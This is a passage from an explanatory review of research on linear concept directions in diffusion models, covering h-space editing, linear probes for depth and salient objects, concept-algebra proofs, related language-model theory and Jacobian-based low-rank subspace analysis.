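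To test whether the shifts were stable over denoising steps, Kwon and colleagues averaged them over steps as well as images and added this single vector at every edited step. The results were again similar, apart from occasional differences in details such as hair. However, they edited only the early part of generation, which for smiling ran from step 1,000 (pure noise) to step 513. The distance between the step-specific shifts and their average grew as denoising went on, and they suspect that consistency declines toward the end. Their evidence for a stable direction is therefore stronger at high noise than at low noise.

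The variety of the training data also matters. Most of these models were trained only on faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. In a model trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of many kinds of object, a single orange, a group of oranges and a sliced orange had different representations, so Kwon and colleagues had to collect similar images before they could train an edit.

In the paper's largest human study, 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a rival method that retrains the whole model. Overall, they preferred Asyrp in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes, 63% for styles outside the training data and 77% for churches. They judged image quality and how natural the change looked, so the study evaluates Asyrp as an editing tool but does not test linearity.

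### Directions without text guidance

If h-space has its own concept directions, researchers should be able to find them without CLIP. Haas and colleagues tried this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated many faces with an unconditional (promptless) model and computed the principal components of the middle activations separately at each step. Several of the leading components corresponded to pose, gender, age or smiling. Random shifts of the same length barely changed the image, and larger ones quickly degraded it.

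Because the components have a separate vector for each step, this experiment doesn't test stability over steps. It shows that some human concepts account for much of the variation in h-space, at least for faces. In models trained on churches and bedrooms, the components were harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of structure in such data, whereas aligned face pictures all have the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place.

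They also used the difference method used to steer language models, and labeled the generated faces with a classifier. A few examples were enough to find a good smile direction in h-space, but the same method needed more than 200 when applied to the starting noise.

These directions often changed more than the intended attribute. Haas and colleagues edited 100 random faces at a time and used CLIP to score the changes in five attributes. To separate two directions, they subtracted from the first its projection onto the second:

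$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2 .$$

For each edit, the table gives the intended change and the largest side effect, before and after the projections onto the other four directions were removed.

| Edit | Intended change, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended change, after | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
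| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

The original glasses direction changed apparent age about twice as much as it changed glasses, probably because older people in the training data wear glasses more often. A difference of averages picks up such correlations, and the weights of a probe can too. Projection removed most of the unwanted effects on age and gender, but the corrected glasses direction affected hats more than the original did (0.36 compared with 0.14). Comparisons between attributes are only approximate because CLIP may be more sensitive to some changes than to others.

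Haas and colleagues tested how much of the picture h-space controls by swapping the middle activations of two images at every step while keeping each image's noise. High-level features such as gender moved with the activations, but the background did not. Kwon and colleagues had likewise found that their edits mostly affected the main object and rarely changed the overall style or peripheral objects.

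Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a network to discover up to 256 directions at once. One part of the system shifted an image along a randomly chosen direction by a random amount, and a second part had to identify both from the images before and after. This encouraged directions with distinct, consistent effects, while a third network penalised unrealistic images. For faces, the system identified the correct direction 93% of the time. But when human assessors marked whether each direction gave a change that was smooth, consistent and easy to interpret, the average score was 0.28 out of 1. The highest average was 0.52, for handwritten digits.

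Many of the directions mixed attributes, such as the thickness and width of a digit, so a direction can have a consistent effect without matching a human concept. The shifts again came from a network that takes the activation as input. Zhang and colleagues reported only two example edits that replaced those shifts with fixed averages.

Other work, such as *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), found directions from derivatives computed for each image. It belongs with the later research on local linearity.

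### Stricter tests with fixed vectors

In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) learned a single vector $c$ for each concept instead of the more flexible $f_t$, and used it for every image, prompt and denoising step. They worked with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on far more varied pictures than the earlier face models.

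To learn "female", for example, they generated images from the prompt "a photo of a female face". They then added noise to these images and asked the frozen model to predict it with the prompt "a photo of a face", adding $c$ to the middle activations. The training loss was the model's ordinary denoising loss:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{"a photo of a face"}, c)\big\rVert^2 .$$

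Since the prompt no longer mentions gender, $c$ can reduce the loss by supplying that information. Training requires no CLIP loss or human labels. A "male" vector learned with the prompt "person" also worked with prompts such as "doctor" and "manager". This transfer is better evidence for a shared direction than edits with $f_t$, because the vector does not change with the image.

Reversing the sign was less successful. Li and colleagues found that learning a separate "anti-sexual" vector suppressed sexual content more effectively than subtracting a vector learned for sexual content. They learned the "anti-sexual" vector from images generated with a negative prompt, which specifies what the model should avoid. If effects were exactly proportional to the shift, subtraction should have worked about as well. But "not sexual" covers many kinds of picture, so it may not be the opposite of "sexual"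 in the way that "young" is the opposite of "old".

A stable editing vector also doesn't imply stable activations. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) wanted to read concept vectors directly from the middle activations that different prompts produced, but in ordinary generation these activations depended heavily on the denoising step and mixed several attributes. The researchers obtained more usable vectors after adding a small set of weights that let the model estimate the final image in one pass. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" and adding the one for "a portrait of a woman" then turned a picture of a king into one of a queen, much like the word-embedding example.

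The best measurements of how an edit's effect scales with its strength come from speech generation. In *On the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion-Based Text-to-Speech Models*, Varshavsky-Hassid, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) studied a U-Net that generates speech, using 50 texts and 247 speakers. The first principal component of its middle activations correlated at 0.9 with the speaker's gender, while random projections did not correlate significantly. The share of voices that a classifier labelled female rose steadily as they increased the strength of an added male-to-female difference vector. Moving along the second component changed loudness without changing gender.

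A steady rise is still a weaker result than proportionality, but Varshavsky-Hassid and colleagues counted the effects over thousands of samples. They computed a separate direction for each text because the size of the activations depends on the text's length. The results therefore show that a direction works across speakers, but not whether it works across sentences.

There is also some doubt about calling h-space "semantic". *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) points out that this literature doesn't clearly define the word. In StyleGAN, colours that look similar to people have similar representations, but this didn't hold in the diffusion models the paper examined. A space can have useful editing directions even if its distances don't match human judgements of similarity.

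### Linear probes for depth and salient objects

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) starts with probes and then uses interventions, whereas the editing experiments all start with an intervention. It tests whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the layout of a scene, although the model learned from flat images without depth information.

They generated 1,000 images from different prompts, each in 15 denoising steps, and discarded unsuitable ones, such as distorted pictures and black-and-white comics. This left 246 images for training the probes and 371 for testing. They labeled the images with existing computer vision models. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of each pixel, and TRACER marked the salient object, the one that most attracts attention.

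Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers at each step. For depth, the probe takes the activation $a_{ij}$ at each cell of the grid and computes

$$\hat d_{ij} = w^\top a_{ij},$$

then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. The vector $w$ is the same for every cell and every picture. A good score therefore means that depth varies along one direction wherever the object is and whatever it is. The probe for salient objects works in the same way but classifies each cell as object or background.

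They scored the object maps with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. For depth they used the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. As controls, they trained probes on a U-Net with random weights and on the separate network that Stable Diffusion uses to compress and decompress images.

| Activations | Step | Salient object (Dice) | Depth (error) |
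|---|---|---|---|
| Trained U-Net | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Compression network | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Trained U-Net | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Compression network | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| U-Net with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The probes scored higher on the trained U-Net than on one with random weights, which shows that they were not just finding patterns that any large network would produce. The compression network carried some information about the salient object once the image was clean, but very little at step 5, so the compressed image does not explain the U-Net's early scores.

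Most of the probes' improvement came in the first five steps. At step 2, a probe could outline the salient object, although the decoded picture still looked like noise. In one image of a hotel room, the probe found the layout by step 5, but MiDaS could not recover the depth until step 11. This comparison favours the probes, because Chen and colleagues trained a new one for each noise level, while MiDaS was trained on clean photographs. Still, the early scores fit the usual order of denoising, in which broad structure forms first.

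### Changing what the probe reads

To test whether the U-Net uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the salient object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They then used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and continued generation with the same prompt and starting noise. If the U-Net uses the information the probe decodes, the object should appear in the new position.

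They changed the self-attention layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps. Across 1,855 interventions, the median Dice score between the intended outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map and changed all the self-attention layers in the first three steps. The median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

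The objects moved substantially toward the new position, though they did not always end up exactly where intended. An arbitrary disturbance of the activations would be unlikely to move them this way. Later interventions could not move the objects effectively, so position seems to be settled early.

The design closely resembles that of the Othello work, in which researchers edited the model's representation of the board and then checked its predicted moves. Wattenberg worked on both projects, though Chen and colleagues credit the method to earlier experiments on language.

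In Othello, the true board and legal moves are known exactly, whereas the image labels are estimates from MiDaS and TRACER. The same two models were also used to score the edited images, so a systematic error in either could affect both the probe and the score.

The two studies also edited activations differently. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed probe direction to flip a disc in Othello. Chen and colleagues optimised the activations separately for each image, as the first Othello study had done with a nonlinear probe. With a linear probe, plain gradient descent would change each cell's activations only along the probe's direction. Chen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales every coordinate, so the changes followed that direction only roughly. Their experiment is good evidence that the U-Net uses information about layout, but a less direct test of whether adding one fixed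 vector is enough to change the layout.

Chen and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, which used nonlinear probes to find depth information in another diffusion model. The two results need not conflict, because the models were different and a nonlinear probe can succeed whether or not the representation is linear.

The best layer for reading depth also differed from the best layer for making a face smile. At the last denoising step, a probe on the self-attention layer in the narrow middle had a depth error of 0.594, compared with 0.474 for a layer in the second half. Resolution may explain part of the gap, since the middle layer has an 8-by-8 grid and the later one a 16-by-16 grid. Probes on convolutional layers generally did worse than those on self-attention layers and improved only where the grid was very small. Chen and colleagues suggest that judging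 depth requires information from the whole image, which self-attention can gather at any resolution. If so, linear representations of depth should not require a narrow middle layer, which diffusion transformers lack.

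## The argument that concepts form subspaces whatever the architecture, 2023 to 2024

Probes and edits show only how particular trained networks behave. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) tried to prove more generally that concepts correspond to subspaces because of how probabilities combine, "independent of any specific architecture or algorithm". Their proof relies on the fact that the probabilities of independent concepts multiply, so their logarithms add. Victor Veitch, one of the four researchers, also worked on two of the main theories of linearity in language models, which start from different assumptions.

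### The score as a representation of the prompt

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that people caption an image by noticing concepts such as the subject's profession or sex and writing a caption based on them. Conversely, a prompt makes some values of each concept more likely than others. "A portrait of a mathematician" specifies the profession but not the sex, whose probabilities depend on the training data. They call the probabilities of the concept values given a prompt the prompt's concept distribution, $Q$.

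To represent $Q$, they use the score of the images that it describes:

$$s[Q](y) = \nabla_y \log p_Q(y),$$

where $p_Q(y)$ is the probability density of the image $y$ under $Q$. A text-to-image diffusion model already estimates this quantity for noisy images, so the representation requires no extra training. But it is an unusual representation. An activation is one list of numbers, whereas $s[Q]$ is a function that gives a different vector for every image $y$.

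They call a representation arithmetically composable for two concepts, such as style and content, if it is a sum of two parts in separate fixed subspaces, one for each concept. Changing the style then leaves the content part alone. The score has this property if the concepts are causally separable, which means that an image consists of three independent parts: $y_Z$, which depends only on the first concept, $y_W$, which depends only on the second, and $\xi$, which depends on neither. A smooth, invertible function assembles the parts into the picture. The density is then a product,

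$$p_Q(y) = p_Z(y_Z)\; p_W(y_W)\; p(\xi)\; J(y),$$

where $J$ accounts for how the assembling function stretches space. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is a sum of gradients:

$$s[Q](y) = s_Z(y) + s_W(y) + s_0(y).$$

Changing the first concept affects only $s_Z$. The last term is the same for every prompt, so subtracting one score from another cancels it.

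If the first concept has $L$ categories, its subspace at any given image has at most $L-1$ dimensions. To see why, suppose a prompt gives category $l$ the probability $q_l$. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives

$$s_Z(y) = \sum_{l} \pi_l(y)\, s_l(y), \qquad \pi_l(y) = \frac{q_l\, p_l(y)}{\sum_k q_k\, p_k(y)},$$

where $s_l$ is the score for category $l$ alone and $\pi_l(y)$ is the probability that the image $y$ belongs to that category. These weights always sum to 1, so any two such mixtures differ by a combination of the $L-1$ vectors $s_l(y) - s_0(y)$, where $s_0$ now stands for the first category's score. A concept with two categories needs only one direction. If a concept is itself made of separable parts, the bound is the sum of the bounds for the parts. For example, if palette, brushwork and texture had four options each, they would allow 64 styles but need at most nine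 dimensions.

### Changing sex or style in a portrait

In Stable Diffusion, "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produced a man. To change this, Wang and colleagues ran the network on the current noisy image with the prompts "a man" and "a woman" and took the difference between the two scores:

$$d(y) = s[\text{a woman}](y) - s[\text{a man}](y).$$

They kept the original prompt's score except along $d(y)$, where they substituted the value for the prompt "a person":

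$$s_{\text{edit}} = s_{\text{orig}} + \frac{\langle s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{orig}},\, d\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d .$$

The sampler takes one denoising step with the edited score and then repeats the calculation on the slightly cleaner image, with a new $d(y)$. The resulting portraits showed both men and women.

For style, they used 28 prompts that described the mathematician in different styles, such as Art Deco or Cubist, and kept the main axes along which the prompts' scores differed. Replacing the values along these axes with those for "Fauvism style" changed the style of the portrait. The method is slow because every reference prompt requires another pass through the network at every step.

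Another experiment started from "a portrait of a nurse" and, along the sex direction, used the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". This produced androgynous figures rather than some images of men and some of women. A possible reason, based on the formula for mixtures, is that a fixed average keeps pulling equally in both directions. With a prompt such as "a person", the weights $\pi_l(y)$ instead shift toward one category as the image starts to look male or female, so each image ends up as one or the other.

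### Experiments and a failure with deer

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 49 unlikely combinations of style and content, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters compared it with ordinary prompting and with concept composition, which adds the score for the style without projecting it onto a subspace.

| Raters' choice | Average share |
|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 47.6% |
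| Concept composition | 16.4% |
| Ordinary prompting | 16.2% |
| All bad | 19.8% |

The advantage is large, but it may not come entirely from the projection, because concept algebra also used only the original prompt for the first 20% of the steps to preserve the content. The test also measures editing success and does not directly compare how well scores fit the predicted subspaces.

The other comparisons are individual examples. In one, a negative prompt for "male" failed to make a portrait of a king look less male, but concept algebra with the prompt "female" succeeded. Negative prompting subtracts a whole score, so it can also change anything else the model associates with the unwanted concept.

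Wang and colleagues expected the method to fail for concepts that are not causally separable, such as sex and species. Male deer usually have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image shows sex independently of species. They computed a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and tried to use it to turn a nurse into a man. The edit failed, although a direction from "a man" and "a woman" had worked on nurses. The failure fits the theory, but it is a single case, and the deer prompts changed the setting as well as the species.

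### Separable concepts can become mixed in noise

A diffusion model works on noisy images, so causal separability has to hold at every noise level, not just for finished images. Wang and colleagues state this requirement in an appendix. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to meet.

They studied the simpler operation of adding scores to combine concepts:

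$$s = s_b + \sum_i (s_i - s_b),$$

where $s_b$ is the score for a shared background and $s_i$ the score for images with concept $i$. They proved that this works if each concept changes its own set of pixels, these sets are independent, and everything else matches the background. Objects in different places on an empty scene nearly satisfy the conditions. Models trained on simple computer-generated scenes with one object could produce several objects this way, though the results worsened as the number grew. When the background was instead a scene with one object in a random place, the combination often produced no objects at all.

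Style might be separate from content in some abstract set of features, even though it does not occupy its own set of pixels. Bradley and colleagues proved that adding scores gives the right distribution of clean images whenever such features exist, even if nobody knows what they are. The proof does not guarantee that a diffusion sampler can reach that distribution, because noise is added to the pixels and can make features dependent that were independent in the clean image. The sampler is guaranteed to reach it if the features are related to the pixels by a rotation or reflection, but not in general.

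According to the theorem for clean images, any two object colours should combine equally well. In the experiment, yellow objects combined with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or gray ones. Yellow differed from the gray background mainly in the blue channel, where the blue, cyan and magenta objects stayed close to the background value. In a larger text-to-image model, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", but combining it with "photo of a horse" gave strange results because both prompts specify the main subject. Causal separability therefore seems to depend on the particular pair of concepts and often to hold only approximately.

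### The corresponding proofs for language models

Park and colleagues use an easier condition for language models. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language and sex are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Translation from English into French and translation from English into Russian are not, because one word can't undergo both changes. Sex and species are causally separable, since "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" all exist, but pictures of them violate Wang and colleagues' condition for images.

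Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the model's word vectors. Using this product is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. The assumption leaves several possible inner products, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest.

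"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports tests of 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each concept, the tests checked whether the difference between the vectors for two words, such as "king" and "queen", aligned with the average difference for the concept's other word pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, these differences aligned much more closely than the differences between 100,000 random pairs. Adding a male-to-female vector also steered the model's predictions. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king" without the vector and "queen" with the vector at strength 0.2. At 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five.

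These theorems assume that the differences are parallel and derive the consequences, but they don't explain why training would make them parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a simplified model of language in which every word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts and a context determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

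Their first explanation applies when the context leaves a concept open. Suppose the odds of "female" against "male" don't depend on the other concepts, as would be the case if the concepts were independent. Then the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" has the same dot product with every such context vector as the difference between those for "woman" and "man", so the two differences are equal within the space that those context vectors span.

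Their second explanation applies when the context settles the concept, and it depends on how language models learn. The softmax function turns dot products into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the correct word. Let $w_1$ be the vector for a context that requires a female word and $v$ the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". The model's odds of "king" against "queen" are then

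$$\exp(-w_1^\top v).$$

The correct value is zero, which no finite vector can produce. Gradient descent can always reduce the loss by increasing $w_1^\top v$, and as it does, the direction of $v$ approaches the one that best separates female contexts from male ones. The optimization problem and the contexts are the same for every pair of words that differs only in sex, so all the difference vectors turn toward that direction.

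Jiang and colleagues proved this for a small part of the training problem, first with fixed context vectors and then with both sets of vectors changing. In the second case they assumed the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. In less restrictive simulations, they trained models on randomly generated distributions over three to seven concepts, and the average cosine between word differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with matching word differences than with unrelated ones, but less closely than in the simulations.

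Liu and colleagues dropped the requirement that each word reveal all its concepts, but their proof still depends on softmax. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, either all models that give the same next-word probabilities allow a given linear probe or none do. But differences between vectors that are parallel in one such model need not be parallel in another, because the parts of the vectors that do not affect the probabilities can differ arbitrarily. The theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities, whereas separately trained models agree only approximately.

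### Random directions are nearly orthogonal too

Park and colleagues also reported that most of the concept directions they tested were almost orthogonal under their inner product. This is weak evidence on its own, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also almost orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of the LLaMA-2 model they used.

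*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection in detail, mainly against a later extension of the theory, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park et al. represent categories such as kinds of animal as the corners of a polytope. *Intricacies* repeated the tests with meaningless categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found much the same geometry. It found this geometry with random, untrained word vectors too. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Whitening contributes to the effect because it makes the vocabulary's vectors closer to orthogonal, whatever the words mean.

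Lee and colleagues agree that this weakens the evidence for the causal inner product. But it doesn't explain why word pairs for the same concept align, since random differences in so many dimensions would almost never align. The directions weren't all orthogonal either. The capitalisation direction overlapped with several translation directions, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

Angles can be just as arbitrary inside a network. In standard dot-product attention, multiplying the query vectors by any invertible matrix and the key vectors by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that angles between directions in the query and key spaces are not properties of the model. The argument applies equally to diffusion transformers and language models that use this form of attention.

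### Which assumptions hold for image diffusion

Jiang and colleagues write that linear structure results from how a model learns probabilities, so it is not specific to an architecture. That may be true among models that end in a softmax over words. An image diffusion model does not end in one, though its attention layers may use softmax for a different purpose.

The training loss also differs. The posterior mean minimises diffusion's squared error and has finite pixel values, so the network can in principle output it exactly. The network's vectors therefore don't have to keep growing, as they do when a softmax is trained towards a probability of zero. Gradient descent may favour linear structure in diffusion models for some other reason, but Jiang and colleagues' proof does not provide one.

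| Theory | What is linear | Main assumptions | Does image diffusion meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The score at one noisy image | The model learns the true distribution; concepts are separable at every noise level | Approximately, for some concepts |
| Park and colleagues | Word vectors and last-layer activations | Softmax output; parallel differences between word pairs | No |
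| Jiang and colleagues | Word vectors and last-layer activations | Softmax output; each word reveals its concepts; either matching odds, or cross-entropy loss and gradient descent | No, apart from gradient descent |

### From the score to hidden activations

Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to diffusion models of any architecture if its assumptions hold. But it falls short of the linear representation hypothesis in two ways.

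First, the theorem does not provide one vector that works for every image. The sex direction $d(y)$ depends on the noisy image $y$, and the method recomputes it at every step. The full functions lie in a fixed subspace, but a single point in that subspace can specify a different pixel change for every image. For example, $d(y)$ might change different pixels depending on where the face is in the picture. Kwon and colleagues found that smile vectors from one face could be reused on others, which the theorem does not predict.

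Second, the score is the network's output, and the theorem barely constrains the network's hidden activations. Suppose someone distorted the activations of a middle layer with a smooth, invertible, nonlinear function and altered the next layer to undo the distortion. The network would produce the same scores, but a concept that had followed a straight line in that layer could now follow a curve. Even in the last layer, the theorem does not constrain any components of each patch vector that a diffusion transformer's final linear map discards.

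The language-model theorems are similarly limited, because they cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite these proofs to justify linear methods in earlier layers, and Park and colleagues say that their own work does not cover those layers. Most steering and probing is done there, so the successes in those layers still lack a proof in either kind of model.

Wang and colleagues mention the editing directions in the U-Net's middle layer but leave open how they relate to the score. An answer would be useful in practice because adding a vector to one layer takes much less computation than evaluating several scores at every step. The answer depends partly on how quickly directions such as $d(y)$ change from one image to the next, which researchers can study using the network's derivatives around individual images.

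## Low-dimensional subspaces and local linearity, 2023 to 2026

Any smooth function is almost linear for small enough changes to its input, so linear behavior around one image is not by itself evidence about how a network represents concepts. It matters more how large a change the linear approximation can handle and whether the same directions are important for other images. An editing vector that works on every image needs the approximation to hold for changes as large as the edit, and it needs directions that are shared across images.

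The basic tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. If $J$ is the Jacobian at one noisy image, a small change $v$ to that image changes the output by about $Jv$. The singular value decomposition of $J$ ranks the possible changes by the size of their effect. It gives pairs of unit vectors $v_i$ and $u_i$ with

$$J v_i = \sigma_i u_i, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

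so $v_1$ is the input direction to which the output is most sensitive. If all but a few of the $\sigma_i$ are close to zero, $J$ has low rank, and most changes to the input have almost no effect on the output.

### Directions from the derivatives at one image

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied this to the part of a U-Net that turns a noisy image $x_t$ into the middle layer's activation $h_t$. Distances between noisy images mostly reflect the noise, so they measured a change to the image by its effect in h-space:

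$$\lVert v \rVert_{\text{pb}}^2 = \lVert Jv \rVert^2 = v^\top J^\top J v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

This is called a pullback metric because it carries a measure of length from one space back to another. Among pixel changes of equal size, $v_1$ has the greatest pullback length. For a 256-by-256-pixel image and a middle layer with 32,768 numbers, $J$ has over six billion entries. Park and colleagues therefore approximated the leading 50 directions by repeated multiplication, which took three to four minutes on one graphics card.

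To edit a photograph, they used DDIM inversion to find its starting noise, denoised it to a chosen step, changed $x_t$ once and let the model finish. Adding $v$ directly sometimes left visible noise. They got cleaner pictures by adding the change that $v$ causes in the predicted noise:

$$\tilde x = x + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x + v) - \epsilon_\theta(x)\big].$$

They don't know why this works better.

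The method uses no labels, yet some directions changed age, gender, species or facial expression. Random directions badly distorted the pictures, but when Park and colleagues projected a random direction onto the span of the leading directions, the result was a clean change, such as a new pose. This suggests that meaningful changes lie in a fairly small subspace, though the evidence consists of example pictures. Individual directions could still mix attributes. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, probably because few women in the training data have beards.

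The pullback metric assumes that ordinary distances in h-space are meaningful. Park and colleagues based this assumption on the editing results of Kwon and colleagues. But doubling one channel of the middle layer and halving the next layer's weights for that channel would change the singular vectors without changing the images the model generates. Angles between concept directions in language models depend on the choice of inner product for the same reason.

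### Transfer between images, steps and prompts

Park and colleagues compared the subspaces that the leading $u_i$ span for 15 images. They measured the distance between two subspaces as $\sqrt{\sum_k \theta_k^2}$, where the $\theta_k$ are the principal angles between them, which are all zero if the subspaces coincide. The subspaces of different images were most similar at pure noise ($t = 1$) and diverged as denoising moved toward the clean image ($t = 0$).

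Reusing an edit on a second image required converting $v$ into its h-space counterpart $u$, projecting $u$ onto the second image's subspace and converting the result back into a pixel change. The edit had the same meaning on the new image at $t = 1$, but the results were poor at $t = 0.6$, even though the method adapts the direction to each image.

The directions also changed different properties at different steps, altering coarse ones such as age and species at $t = 1$ and finer ones such as the colour of a nose at $t = 0.6$. A shared direction therefore seems more plausible for broad attributes, which the model determines early, than for details. Kwon and colleagues' evidence for reusable vectors also came mostly from high noise levels.

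How much an image's subspace changed from step to step depended on the training data. It stayed fairly similar in models trained on aligned faces or on flowers, but changed much more in a model trained on the more varied ImageNet.

In Stable Diffusion, the directions also depended on the prompt. With "lion" as the prompt, all the leading directions produced lion-like features. Across 50 captions, similar captions gave similar subspaces, and the prompt's influence weakened below about $t = 0.7$. Edits at pure noise ($t = 1$) caused drastic, unexpected changes except in landscapes, so the successful transfer at that timestep applies to the models without prompts.

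### From noisy image to clean estimate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, studied the derivatives of the posterior mean $\hat x_0$, the model's estimate of the clean image. Every diffusion model provides this estimate, so the method doesn't need a narrow middle layer. For a unit vector $v$ and a step of size $\lambda$, the linear approximation is

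$$\hat x_0(x_t + \lambda v) \approx \hat x_0(x_t) + \lambda J v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t}.$$

The experiments covered a U-Net, two transformers and the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF. The rank of $J$ here is the number of its largest singular values needed to account for about 98% of the sum of all its squared singular values. In every model, this rank was less than a tenth of the full dimension between $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.7$, but close to the full dimension near pure noise and near the clean image.

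The noise prediction does not have this low rank. It is a weighted difference between $x_t$ and $\hat x_0$, so it still changes when $x_t$ changes in a way that does not affect $\hat x_0$.

To test linearity, Chen and colleagues compared the network's output after a step of size $\lambda$ with the linear approximation. At about $t = 0.7$, the two vectors had nearly the same length and direction even for $\lambda = 40$. That is a large step, since pure noise for the smallest images they used has a length of about 55. The approximation was worse at low noise levels.

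Both measures compare whole outputs, however, and the two outputs share the starting estimate $\hat x_0(x_t)$. If a step changes the image only a little, the outputs will look alike even when the predicted change is wrong. A stricter test would compare only the predicted change with the actual change.

### The mixture of low-rank Gaussians

To explain these findings, Chen and colleagues assumed that clean images lie on $K$ flat subspaces that are orthogonal to one another and have far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Each subspace is equally likely, and the images on it follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. If the columns of $M_k$ are an orthonormal basis of subspace $k$, the posterior mean is

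$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sum_{k} w_k(x_t)\, M_k M_k^\top x_t, \qquad w_k(x_t) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\lVert M_k^\top x_t\rVert^2\right).$$

The ideal denoiser projects the noisy image onto every subspace and takes a weighted average of the projections, giving longer projections more weight. Each projection is linear, so all the nonlinearity comes from the weights.

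Chen and colleagues proved three consequences:

- The rank of the Jacobian is at most the sum of the subspaces' dimensions.
- The error of the linear approximation is of order $\lambda^2\,\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, so it shrinks as noise increases.
- As $t$ approaches 1, the leading singular vectors span all the subspaces together.

A small example shows where the linear approximation works. Suppose the clean data lie on the first two axes of three-dimensional space, and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. The weight of each axis is proportional to $\exp(\tfrac12 \times \text{coordinate}^2)$. At the point $(2, 0.5, 0)$, the two exponentials are 7.39 and 1.13, so the first axis has a weight of 0.87. At $(2, 2, 0)$, each axis has a weight of 0.5.

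The table shows what happens when the first coordinate falls by 1. The third coordinate of the output is always zero, so the table omits it.

| Starting point | Output there | Linear prediction after the step | Actual output after the step | Error as a share of the actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0) | (1.23, 0.05) | (0.29, 0.13) | (0.42, 0.14) | 16% |
| (2, 2, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.35, 1.41) | (0.13, 1.16) | 75% |

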